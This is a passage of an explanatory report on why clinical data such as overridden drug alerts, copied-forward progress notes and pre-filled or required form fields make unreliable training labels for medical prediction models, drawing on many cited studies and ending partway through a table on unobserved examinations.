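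That average combines types of warning that differed widely. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney function ones. Prescribers overrode the two types at similar rates (77.4% for allergies and 78.0% for kidney function), so they look equally unhelpful in the log. The other types that prescribers overrode most often were suggestions to switch to a drug on the preferred list (85.0%) and warnings based on the patient's age (79.0%).

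Other studies found the same contrast. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, summarizes one in which reviewers approved more than 96% of allergy overrides, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For kidney warnings, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that reviewers approved 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%), which is higher than 12% but still a minority.

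Estimates of how many drug interaction overrides are appropriate vary widely. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode most often, and found that 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Across the 23 studies in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of appropriate interaction overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so much of this variation probably comes from differences between studies in the warnings, the patients and the definition of "appropriate".

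*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) tested the override reason that should make the best training label. In six intensive care units at a US teaching hospital, clinicians gave "Inaccurate warning" as the reason for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1.0%). Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode a warning ever used it. Reviewers checked the 93 of these overrides that involved doses, allergies or drug interactions and judged 61 (66%) appropriate.

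Overrides of allergy warnings were the most often justified, at 40 of 48. In one case, the software had matched an allergy entry for heparin with an order for potassium chloride because both came in saline. In another, a seafood allergy recorded as an iodine allergy set off a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay, so the others could cause the same warning again.

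The reviewers accepted none of the 15 interaction overrides. They rejected an override if the interaction put the patient at risk of its particular harm, however rare that harm was, and the paper concedes that few interaction warnings could be "inaccurate" by this standard. Most of these warnings concerned a disturbance of the heart rhythm, and intensive care doctors may have considered the risk under control because they were watching the patient closely. The result is therefore weak evidence that the doctors were careless. But it suggests that clinicians and reviewers can mean different things by the same phrase, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the phrase as a label.

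### Alert fatigue and individual habits

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, describes it as a shift from deliberate to quick, automatic judgement. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and observed the nurses at only one point in time, so it can't show that the number of alerts caused these differences.

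If fatigue works this way, an override depends partly on the other warnings the clinician has seen that day, so the same warning about the same patient could get a different label on a shift with fewer warnings.

Whether a warning is overridden also depends on the prescriber. In the study of kidney warnings, the 40 prescribers who had triggered more than 20 warnings in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for everyone else. These differences make the error in the label systematic. They also make overrides easy to predict for a model that has the prescriber's identity as an input.

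### Models trained on the clicks

Poly, Islam and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020), trained five kinds of model on 6,453 prescriptions from a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Each prescription had triggered a software warning that the drug didn't match the patient's diagnosis. The label was whether the physician accepted or rejected the warning. The inputs were the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity.

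The best model, a neural network, reached an AUROC of 0.94. Poly and colleagues split the prescriptions at random, so the same physicians could appear in both the training and the test data, and the model could score well by learning each one's habits. They see this as a strength, because they wanted predictions tailored to each physician. They propose that the software hide a warning the physician is likely to reject, or show it without interrupting, and email each physician a weekly report of the alerts. They didn't include override reasons among the inputs, and their evaluation didn't cover whether the physicians had been right.

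The first model of this kind to go into use was in New York. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes work on a reminder to offer the shingles vaccine. The reminder had appeared 695,311 times in just over two years. Clinicians responded to it in 16% of visits and ordered the vaccine in 5%. Individual clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%.

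Their label was whether the clinician responded to the reminder in any way or ordered the vaccine during the visit. Postponing the reminder or recording that the patient had refused counted as a response. Even an explicit override therefore counted in the reminder's favor, whereas in Taiwan a rejection counted against the warning. Labels from the two hospitals couldn't be pooled, although both came from clicks on warnings.

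The model had an AUROC of 0.919. In a simulation on past visits, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 reminders that the model ranked in the lower half, so the team chose to hide that half. For six weeks, they switched the model on and off in alternate weeks. Weekly reminders fell from about 6,124 to 3,541, while vaccine orders went from 331 to 326, a difference well within chance. Three weeks with the model on and three with it off are too few to rule out a moderate drop in vaccinations, but a large one is unlikely.

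Nobody checked whether the hidden reminders were appropriate for the patients. Chen and colleagues inferred this from how clinicians responded. Orders followed only 6.43% of reminders in December 2018, and they took this to mean that clinicians "view a majority of these alerts as inappropriate". But a doctor could also ignore a correct reminder because the patient had come about chest pain and there was no time to discuss vaccines.

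### Hidden warnings produce no new labels

Chen and colleagues point out that they couldn't measure how clinicians would have responded to a reminder the model had hidden. This affects training as well as evaluation, because they retrained the model every day on a growing set of visits, and the clinician's own record of responses influenced its decisions most.

If a doctor ignores the vaccine reminder for several months, the model hides most of that doctor's reminders, which leaves few chances to respond to one. If the doctor later comes to favour the vaccine more, the log will be slow to reflect the change, and the model will keep hiding reminders because of the old record. The doctor's patients will also be less likely to get a reminder than a colleague's patients, however much they need the vaccine.

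The New York system was partly protected against this because it never hid reminders at a patient's first primary care visit and didn't yet cover walk-in visits, so new responses kept coming in from both. The weeks during the pilot when the model was switched off supplied more. A hospital that leaves such a model on permanently could get the same benefit by still showing a random share of the warnings the model would hide.

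### What a perfect model would hide

Suppose the model correctly predicted every override in the 2014 outpatient research, and the clinic hid those warnings. The model's AUROC against the label would be 1, and the clinic would hide 82,889 warnings and leave 74,594.

If the reviewers' 53% held for all the overrides, about 43,900 of the hidden warnings were ones that prescribers were right to dismiss. They were wrong to dismiss the other 39,000 or so. As a label for "not useful", the override would have a PPV of 53%. (These are rough figures, since they stretch a sample of 600 over the whole set. Sensitivity is unknown, because the reviewers didn't look at warnings that prescribers had accepted.)

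Most of the harm would come from hiding certain types of warning. Of every 100 kidney warnings, the model would hide 78, including about 69 that the prescriber should have acted on. Of every 100 allergy warnings, it would hide 77, but the prescriber should have acted on only about 6 of those. The label gives the model no way to tell these cases apart, because it records the same click for both.

### When the click is the right target

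Developers reasonably reply that the prescribers had dismissed all 39,000 of those warnings, so hiding them would have prevented many interruptions without changing any prescriptions. If the aim is to interrupt people less, the override is what the model should predict, and there is no specification error.

Many warnings should also be removed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 warnings about 20 drugs, including some that physicians had accepted, and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose warnings physicians often overrode, so the figure reflects the least useful warnings rather than warnings in general.

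The reply works for the shingles reminder, where a missed prompt does little harm and there will probably be another chance at a later visit. It also works for allergy warnings, since chart review has independently shown that most of those overrides are sound. In both cases, the model will preserve how clinicians currently respond, so the hospital has to be content with those responses.

If prescribers wrongly dismiss most kidney warnings, however, the hospital has a safety problem, and hiding the warnings would reduce annoyance but also remove the evidence of that problem. Prescribers might also have read the kidney warnings if they had received fewer warnings of other kinds. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested a machine-learning system that raised alerts at a rate of only 2.28% across 438,596 prescriptions, and clinicians accepted 56.55%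 of the alerts. This only suggests that fewer warnings get more attention, because the system's warnings differ from ordinary ones in other ways too. Acceptance isn't a clean label either, because some clinicians resolved an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may leave the prescription unchanged.

Clinicians' responses can also be used to improve the warnings. VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that looks for patterns in these responses and suggests improvements. Some of the dismissals it found came from problems with workflow, training or staffing, and a model built only to hide warnings would have concealed those problems.

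The developers' reply fails if overrides are used to teach a model good care. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using them to train reward models, which score an AI system's outputs by how much people would prefer them and so guide its further training. According to the paper, earlier work predicted overrides in order to suppress or audit them, and never used them as preference data. Its framework includes a "modify" response for clinicians who change a recommendation instead of rejecting it, which is more informative than a dismissal alone. But a system trained to prefer whatever clinicians did would learn from the kidney overrides that ignoring poor kidney function is good practice.

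### Reading the comments

Some clinicians type a comment when they override an alert, which can reveal information that a click alone doesn't record. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians kept responding that the patient was already on insulin, and researchers found that the alert's logic missed some earlier doses. In another study the paper cites, a simple text classifier picked out the important comments, which helped researchers find malfunctions in 26% of the alert rules.

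Vanderbilt's clinicians wrote 85,886 comments in one year, too many for staff to read. Liu and colleagues gave 3,919 of them, about eight different alerts, to the language model GPT-4 and to two physicians, and asked each to summarize the reasons clinicians gave. Five experts then rated the summaries without knowing which were GPT-4's. GPT-4's summaries averaged 3.4 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' averaged 2.7, with little difference in accuracy or clarity.

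A hospital can learn from the summaries why people say they override warnings, but not whether those people were right. A comment like "defer to primary team" also doesn't show whether the primary team ever heard about the warning.

Clinicians' responses to warnings written by language models are no easier to interpret. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial from June 2026, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which a language model had raised its most serious alert. The panel rated 918 of the outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Since the panel gave only 82 outputs a lower rating, it considered at least 150 of the 232 rejected outputs sound, and using rejection as a label for bad advice would mislabel most of them.

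Some recent projects have pharmacists assess alerts instead of relying on clinicians' clicks. For *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026), two pharmacists independently judged whether each alert had fired correctly, was relevant to the patient and was useful. Keeping these questions separate makes sense, because a warning can be correct in general and still pointless for a particular patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), pharmacists found the content of 82.7% of 647 mostly high-severity alerts appropriate, a much higher share than typical override rates would suggest.

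That approach needs two pharmacists for every alert. For allergies, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reduces the work by using evidence in the patient's record that they have tolerated the drug.

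## Copied notes, from the spread of electronic charts to 2026

Clinicians write comments on warnings at the time, but much of the text in progress notes is copied forward from earlier notes and is older than the date above it. Developers who take labels from notes usually treat that date as the day someone made the observation, which may be wrong.

### Why clinicians copy

*Following the money* (Zhang, Shubina and colleagues, 2013) describes the record system used by practices at two Boston hospitals. A "Copy" button put an entire earlier note into a new note for the same patient, under the current date. Other systems let clinicians select a passage anywhere in the chart, including a colleague's note, and paste it. Before signing, the clinician is supposed to update whatever has changed.

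The way records are organized encourages copying. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, explain that US software still imitates the paper chart, in which each author writes a new document for each visit or hospital day. Nobody can keep a single summary up to date, so a fact that is still true becomes hard to find unless someone copies it into the latest note. They calculate that a physician seeing ten patients in a day would have to read about 85 pages across 691 notes.

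Payment rules gave doctors another reason to copy notes. AHRQ's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* explains that Medicare's older guidelines based the price of a visit partly on how many body systems the doctor asked about and examined, so a long examination pasted from the previous visit could support a higher charge. Guidelines introduced from 2021 count only what is relevant to the visit. Doctors have since spent somewhat less time writing notes, but the notes have kept getting longer.

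The same commentary names saving time as a key motive. But *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) found that in an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon, the copied share of trainee doctors' notes barely rose on days when they had more notes to write (a correlation of 0.07).

### How much of a note is old

*Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017) provides the most direct measurement of copying. It examined 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians on a general medicine service at a San Francisco hospital. After an update, the hospital's software recorded whether clinicians had typed each character in a signed note, pasted it, or imported it from another source such as a medication list, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Clinicians Copy and Paste About Half of Text in EHR Progress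 Notes*. In a typical note, 18% of the text was typed, 46% copied and 36% imported, as the patient safety organization ECRI (2017) reported.

Most records don't include this information, so researchers compare the wording of notes instead. Steinkamp and colleagues did this for 104 million notes on nearly two million patients in a Philadelphia health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a ten-word run that had already appeared in that patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier writing, and the rest from other people's notes.

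The duplicated share of the text rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise may come from the method. The data began in January 2015, so a sentence that a doctor copied that year from a 2014 note would have counted as new.

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, avoided this problem by including only notes whose author had written an earlier note on the same patient. In about a million outpatient notes from Portland, the median overlap rose more slowly, from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. Not all of this overlap came from copying, since in 2018 clinicians copied only 14.7% of the text, while templates inserted 55.9%.

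The newest figures, from the Portland intensive care unit, list copied and templated text separately. The copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The copied share of supervising physicians' notes didn't change.

American billing can't fully explain the repetition, because British notes are repetitive too. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) compared successive notes of the same type from the Boston MIMIC database and from stroke patients at King's College Hospital in London. Average overlap ranged from about 43% to 65%, depending on the measure.

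Repetition also differs between specialties. In *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*, Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017) studied the notes of 500 transplant patients in Minnesota. They estimated that 75% of the content of pediatric notes was redundant, compared with 66% in internal medicine and 55% in surgery. Labels taken from copied text are therefore likely to contain systematic error.

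### One suspicion, five positive labels

Suppose a patient arrives at the hospital breathless. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism (PE), a blood clot in the lungs, and orders a CT scan, which shows no clot. A developer later labels every note that contains "PE" as positive.

| Day | What happened | Text in the note | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor suspects a clot and orders a scan | "Possible PE, CT ordered" (typed) | 1 |
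| 2 | Scan shows no clot | Same text, copied | 1 |
| 3 | Team treats pneumonia | Same text, copied | 1 |
| 4 | Patient improves | Same text, copied | 1 |
| 5 | Patient goes home | Same text, copied | 1 |

The program counts five positives for a patient who never had a clot. A better program might recognize "possible" as a sign of doubt, but it would still find that doubt in the day-five note, three days after the scan ruled out a clot.

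The copies make a suspicion from day one look current on day five. If the clot had been real, a model meant to predict new clots would have learned from four wrong dates. The copies also make the problem seem to last until someone deletes the sentence, so its apparent duration depends on the doctor's editing habits.

The third error is false repetition, in which one doctor's judgment, copied into four more notes, looks like five separate judgments. Suppose 10% of such patients have a clot, and each independent mention triples the odds. One mention would raise the probability to 25%, and five independent mentions would raise it to 96%. The four copies add no evidence, so the probability should stay at 25%. Requiring at least two mentions, to screen out stray ones, wouldn't help because the copies would meet that requirement.

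Copying also affects which patients a model learns from most. Suppose ten patients had the same false alarm and nine of their doctors deleted the phrase after the scan. Those nine patients would contribute one false positive each, and the tenth, whose doctor left the phrase in, would contribute five, more than a third of the total.

Real notes contain similar errors. In *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (2021), Payne, Keller and colleagues found a copied plan at two Seattle hospitals that read "will obtain MRI" in a note that already contained the MRI results. Copied plans can also describe care that never happens. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues recount a case in which an admission note mentioned heparin to prevent clots. Staff copied the statement for four days, but nobody ordered the drug, and the patient later returned with a pulmonary embolism. A "received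 heparin" label taken from any of those notes would have been wrong.

Sometimes the copied text describes a different person. AHRQ describes a man whose chart listed a cesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years because someone had copied in the history of his wife, who often came to the clinic with him. A developer could catch that error by checking the patient's sex, but a copied history of diabetes would look plausible.

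### Did the counseling take place?

These cases don't show how often copied text describes something that didn't happen. In 2011, Alexander Turchin and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tested this indirectly by studying lifestyle counseling (advice on diet, exercise and weight) for people with diabetes. If a doctor gives such advice and the patient follows it, the patient's blood sugar should improve. A laboratory measures blood sugar independently of the note.

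*Lifestyle counseling and glycemic control in patients with diabetes* (Medical Xpress, 2011) describes a study of 5,914 adults in primary care. The researchers used software to track counseling records that doctors had copied. Patients with copied records showed no associated improvement in blood sugar, much like patients with no counseling. Newly written counseling records were associated with improvement, as the same group reported in *Following the money*.

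According to that later paper, the software searched notes for phrases such as "encouraged daily walking" and treated a sentence as copied if it was identical to one in the same doctor's previous note on the patient. Its sensitivity ranged from 91% to 97%, depending on the kind of counseling. Copied sentences turned up 76 times as often within one patient's notes as across different patients of the same doctor, which suggests that doctors were copying old notes rather than using a template.

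A label that treats any mention of counseling as proof of counseling would combine both groups of patients, although only one showed the expected benefit. This difference is the best evidence that copied text can be a poor record of events, but it doesn't prove that the conversations described in copied notes never took place. A doctor might give the same advice at every visit to a patient who doesn't follow it, and see no reason to reword the note. Doctors who copy a lot might also differ from other doctors in how they adjust drugs.

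In the follow-up, which covered 155,168 visits, 12,527 of them with copied counseling text, the researchers also examined billing. Doctors could charge more for a visit if they recorded that counseling took up most of the time, so the researchers checked whether copying was associated with higher charges. When a note recorded time spent on counseling, the odds of a higher charge were 70.5% lower if the counseling text was copied than if it was new, and 46.1% lower than at visits with no counseling text.

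The researchers thought it most likely that doctors had copied both the advice and the minutes from an earlier note but billed for the visit that took place. If so, the billing code was more accurate than the note, even though the code determined the payment. Only about 2% of all visits had a record of counseling time, so this result is based on a small part of the data.

A third study from the same hospital is consistent with the first. HealthDay's *Providers' electronic notes tied to better glycemic control* (2015) describes the study, in which researchers measured how much counseling sentences varied between consecutive notes for 10,870 adults with diabetes. Patients whose notes varied more reached their blood sugar target in a median of 26 months, compared with 39 months for the others. But varied notes may come from more attentive doctors, and the researchers didn't observe any conversations.

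### Six days of "moves all extremities"

Copying can also hide a change in the patient. AHRQ's second case is a 38-year-old man who came to the hospital after a motorcycle crash. On day six, a scan showed a little blood or fluid around the spinal cord in his neck, but no compression. None of the progress notes mentioned the finding. From day five to day ten, the surgical team's notes contained an identical examination, filled in from a previous note, with the phrase "moves all extremities".

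The nurses, by contrast, recorded that the patient pulled his legs away from a stimulus on day seven but not on day eight. On day nine, a nurse wrote that he couldn't move his legs and that the team was aware. The team didn't repeat the scan until day 13, when it showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord. Surgeons operated at once, but six months later he was still almost completely paralyzed below the neck injury.

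A developer building an early-warning model for spinal cord compression would want to know when this patient lost movement in his legs. The physicians' notes would mark him as normal through day 10, the nursing notes suggest a change around day 8, and the scan report would date the problem to day 13. A model trained on labels from the physicians' notes would learn that "no paralysis" was the right answer on the days when a warning could have helped.

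Developers who use only physicians' notes may miss information that the physicians overlooked. AHRQ cites research in which attending physicians and residents viewed fewer than a fifth of nurses' notes. Adding nurses' notes to the training data would at least show where they disagree with physicians' notes.

### How often copied text is wrong

Estimates vary with what researchers count as an error. A physician in Seattle read 88 pairs of consecutive daily notes and judged that 23 (26%) contained copied text with a minimal or moderate risk of misleading someone. The physician found no major risk in any pair and no risk at all in the other 65, although the notes overlapped heavily.

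In Portland, a reviewer checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against drug records, scan reports and orders, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. That seems much worse than Seattle's result, but 61% of the errors were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. An omission can produce a false negative label, but copying may not have caused it, since a doctor typing a fresh note can forget the antibiotic too.

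The other errors were 143 statements that conflicted with the record and 58 that had gone out of date, or slightly more than one per note. One note included copied text about stopping a heart drug because the patient had improved, although the patient had since got worse and the team had restarted the drug. Outdated statements were the only type of error that became more common as the copied share of the note increased. The correlation was weak (0.22), and one person judged all the notes, but this is the effect one would expect from copying. The reviewer also found that in 10% of the notes, the physical examination text came entirely from another author.

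### Removing duplicates before training

Copying also distorts what a model learns from clinical text. Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, studied notes on patients with kidney disease at Columbia University, who had an average of 14 notes each. On average, two notes on the same patient shared 29% of their text, compared with 2.9% for notes on different patients. Since all the patients had kidney disease, Cohen and colleagues concluded that most of the overlap within a chart came from copying rather than from similar medical problems.

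The researchers tested two methods that learn from how often words occur together. One finds phrases such as "heart attack", and the other, called topic modeling, groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. If a doctor mentions a knee operation and a skin rash in a note and then copies that note ten times, both methods may treat the pair as a medical pattern.

To control the amount of duplication, the researchers took *Wall Street Journal* articles and repeated some of them. The repetition significantly changed the performance of both methods. They then compared two ways of cleaning the hospital notes:

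- **Last note only.** The developer keeps each patient's most recent note and discards the others. This removes almost all the copying within a chart, but also everything that appeared only in earlier notes.
- **Fingerprinting.** A program breaks each note into short strings of characters and looks for matches with other notes. It removes notes that overlap too much and keeps the rest, so a patient can still have several notes in the data.

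Fingerprinting gave significantly better results, even though the cleaned collection was smaller than the original. The usual advice that more text makes a better model therefore does not always hold.

Newer models seem to lose little when developers remove duplicated text. Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *"Note Bloat" Impacts Deep Learning-Based NLP Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks*, tested two deduplication methods on four prediction tasks, using a public hospital database. Removing repeated text usually did little harm and sometimes improved the predictions significantly. Adding duplicate notes to a patient's record also turned some correct predictions into wrong ones, even though the duplicates contained no new information about the patient.

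In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, Landi and colleagues (2023) studied pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns general patterns from a large body of text. Removing duplicates made pretraining more efficient and didn't harm how well the model later classified clinical text. Grattan and colleagues mention a growing concern that copied errors will contaminate newer language models that help write notes, but they didn't test this.

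Cleaning the input doesn't repair a label that a developer has already taken from copied text. In the PE example, keeping only the last note would leave a false positive dated day five. Keeping only the first appearance of each sentence would move the false positive to day one, when the doctor did at least suspect a clot. The developer would have to look at the scan to learn that there was no clot.

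### Copies on both sides of the test

Developers normally train a model on some of the data and test it on the rest. Cohen and colleagues warn that copying can undermine this test because it makes the two parts hard to keep separate. Suppose each patient has five nearly identical notes, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of notes to training and 20% to testing. The chance that a given test note has at least one near-copy in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

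The model can then do well by recognizing a distinctive sentence and repeating the label that came with it. This is label leakage, and it makes the test score overstate how well the model will do on new patients. The usual remedy is to put all of a patient's notes in either the training set or the test set. *Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes*, for instance, used a test set of 250 notes from 250 patients who weren't in the training data. Cohen and colleagues found 2.9% overlap between patients, which suggests that this removes most of the problem, though it wouldn't catch text copied between patients, such as a wife's history in her husband's chart.

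Splitting by patient doesn't help if the label is copied from the input. A model that reads the notes from days one to four and predicts whether the day-five note will mention PE can get nearly every patient right by checking whether the day-four note mentions it. The developer would see a high AUROC, but the model would be predicting whether doctors copy their notes. To avoid this, the developer needs a label from outside the notes, such as the scan result, or at least a labeling rule that ignores any sentence already in the input.

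### What deleting duplicates would lose

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying is too widespread to be the fault of careless individuals. Some facts about a patient stay true and important for years, and copying is the main way to keep them in view. They warn against simply banning copying, because readers would then have to search for those facts across hundreds of notes. Senior clinicians in Seattle similarly said that notes serve as a collective memory and save colleagues from starting again.

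Searle and colleagues add that repetition can be informative, since a doctor who repeats a finding may be confirming it. If a program deletes every repeated sentence, a patient who still has pneumonia on day four can look the same as one who has recovered, because neither note mentions it. The amount of repetition may also be informative. In Philadelphia, duplication was more common in longer records, and Grattan and colleagues cite studies that link it to readmissions and hospital-acquired infections. A model could use the amount of repetition as a rough sign of how ill a patient is, although it would partly be measuring how much staff had written.

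This defense works well for lasting conditions. If a doctor copies "type 1 diabetes" forward for ten years, the label is almost certainly still right. It works badly for events and changes, such as a new clot, a loss of movement or a conversation on a particular day, because a copied sentence isn't evidence that anything happened on the new date. Many medical models are meant to predict these events.

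Instead of simply keeping or deleting copied text, developers could record when each sentence first appeared, how often staff repeated it and whether anyone edited it. An edited sentence is more likely to describe the current visit because, as *Following the money* points out, changing copied text takes more thought than leaving it alone. *Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes* takes a related approach, with a model that allows for copied text without deleting it.

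Software that logs the source of each character would make this easier, but Rule and colleagues could get such data for only the last two years of their decade of notes. For older records, a program has to use the wording to work out what is new. The best version that Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues tested found 87% of the new, clinically relevant statements, but 38% of the statements it flagged weren't new or relevant. People find the task hard as well. The four medical students who marked up the notes for this test agreed on only 68% of their judgments.

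## Pre-filled and required fields, from 2009

Structured fields on an electronic form each hold one value from a fixed list or range, such as a smoking status or a pain score. Many contain values that nobody wrote or observed, unlike copied sentences, which a clinician originally wrote. Developers like structured fields because turning them into labels takes much less work than reading free text.

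US records gained many pre-filled and required fields after Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act in 2009. *Meaningless Use* (Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the act's Meaningful Use program paid doctors up to $44,000 each through Medicare or $63,750 through Medicaid for using approved software. Adoption among hospitals rose eightfold in six years. Colicchio and colleagues add that payers were starting to pay for measured performance, which increased the demand for data a computer could count. Once the software was in place, any organization that wanted more data could easily have a field added.

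### Four kinds of entry that look like observations

| Source of the entry | What happened | What the database stores |
|---|---|---|
| Default value | The pain score opens at 0 and the nurse doesn't touch it | Pain: 0 |
| Required field | The doctor picks any option that lets the admission go through | Employment: N/A |
| Template | One click inserts a full normal examination, but the doctor only listened to the lungs | "Ears normal, abdomen soft" |
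| Habitual value | An aide glances at the patient and types the usual number | Breaths per minute: 18 |

A database row for a pain score typically records the patient, the score, a time and the name of whoever saved the form. Saving the form attaches that name and time to every value on it, including pre-filled values nobody changed. If the score is pre-filled as 0, a nurse who skips the question leaves the same signed 0 as one who asks and learns that the patient has no pain. Software can log which values a person typed, but a researcher who receives only the finished table can't recover that information.

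### What happens when a hospital changes a default

The clearest way to test the effect of a default is to introduce it and then remove it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of small design changes in hospital software, describes a hospital that wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. Doctors ordered the test for 7% of patients before it became the default, 59.4% while it was the default and 7.5% after the hospital reversed the change. While the default was in place, about half of the patients had an order because of it.

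That default changed the patients' care as well as their records, since an order leads to a blood test. A default finding, such as "no pain", changes only the record, and there is much less evidence about defaults of this kind. In 2013 the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analyzed 324 reports of errors involving default values. In 128, someone had failed to change a default. In 19, the software had overwritten what the user typed, and in 16 it had filled in parameters the user left blank. Most of the reports concerned the timing or dose of treatment. The reports include only errors that staff noticed and reported, so they don't measure how often defaults are wrong. The agency advised hospitals to consider whether users can tell which values a person entered and which the software supplied.

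### Required fields: employment and antibiotics

Guilherme and colleagues tested a required field at a hospital in New York. The state had asked hospitals to collect the employment status of patients admitted from the emergency department, and the hospital's software wouldn't complete an admission without it. The researchers compared clinicians' entries for 100 patients with those of registration clerks, who ask every patient about work.

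Clinicians had entered "N/A" for 92 patients and "retired" for the other eight. Seven of those eight entries matched the clerks' records, and one physician had made all seven. When the researchers asked staff why they didn't fill in the field properly, nearly all said it was irrelevant to the visit. The paper gives two different counts of patients with jobs, 17 and 35, but a careless reader of the clinicians' entries might report zero.

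Work outside the US also found fields that were complete but possibly inaccurate. *Using linked electronic health records to report healthcare-associated infections* compared 3,005 infection reports in England with data from linked hospital records. Staff almost always completed the required fields. Dates of birth matched in 98.6% of cases, but the patient's category (such as inpatient or outpatient) matched in only 54.5% and the consultant's specialty in 56.9%. Some mismatches may come from different definitions, and the comparison doesn't show which source was wrong.

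Health workers in Thailand often left the field for local malaria intensity blank on paper forms because they had no use for it. *Effectiveness of Implementation of Electronic Malaria Information System* found that the same field was 100% complete in the electronic version, probably because someone filled it in during data entry. The paper and electronic values often differed.

Required fields are much more accurate when the clinician already knows the answer and has a reason to care about it. Vanderbilt University Medical Center began requiring a reason for every outpatient antibiotic order in 2022. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking* (Oertli, Staub and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chosen reason matched the diagnosis in the clinician's note in 95.2% of 644 walk-in visits. Diagnosis codes matched in 87.7% of the same visits, and in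 83.3% of visits the year before. The required field is therefore a better label than the diagnosis code for why a patient got an antibiotic.

Carlone, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of antimicrobial orders with expanded indication for use*, also found 95% agreement at the Cleveland Clinic, where the required source of infection matched the chart for 475 of 500 orders. They excluded orders placed through standard sets, where the software preselects the source, so the 95% doesn't cover the entries most exposed to a wrong default. They also cite a review of 14 studies with a median accuracy of 78%. All these comparisons use the chart as the reference, so they show that clinicians were consistent but can't confirm that the patients had the infections.

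The evidence on required fields is thin. The New York study covered 100 patients at one hospital, and nobody has compared relevant and irrelevant fields under the same conditions. Still, the results fit the simple explanation that people answer carefully when the question is part of the job they are doing.

### Examinations that observers didn't see

Templates insert far more text than a single field holds, and older US payment rules encouraged long templates. Rodríguez-Fernández, Loeb and Hier (2022), in *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, warn that long pre-completed templates can record parts of a neurological examination as normal when nobody performed them. They advise against templates that mark every finding "normal" in advance.

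Finding out how much of an examination takes place requires watching it. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had trained observers follow trainee emergency physicians at two US hospitals. The researchers told the physicians that the study was about how they spent their time, to keep them from taking extra care over their notes. Three of the 12 physicians withdrew after learning the real purpose, leaving nine physicians and 180 visits.

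The researchers used audio recordings to check the "review of systems", a list of questions about symptoms in up to 14 body systems. The median note documented all 14, but the median recording supported only five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the documented systems. Much of the gap came from a stock statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that statement, the figure was 54.2%.

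For the physical examination, observers confirmed 53.2% of the 1,429 body systems for which the note described something they could have seen. Where an action was ambiguous, the scoring generally favored the physicians. The errors depended heavily on why the patient had come:

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat exams not observed | Heart and lung exams not observed | Abdominal or genital exams not observed |
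|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
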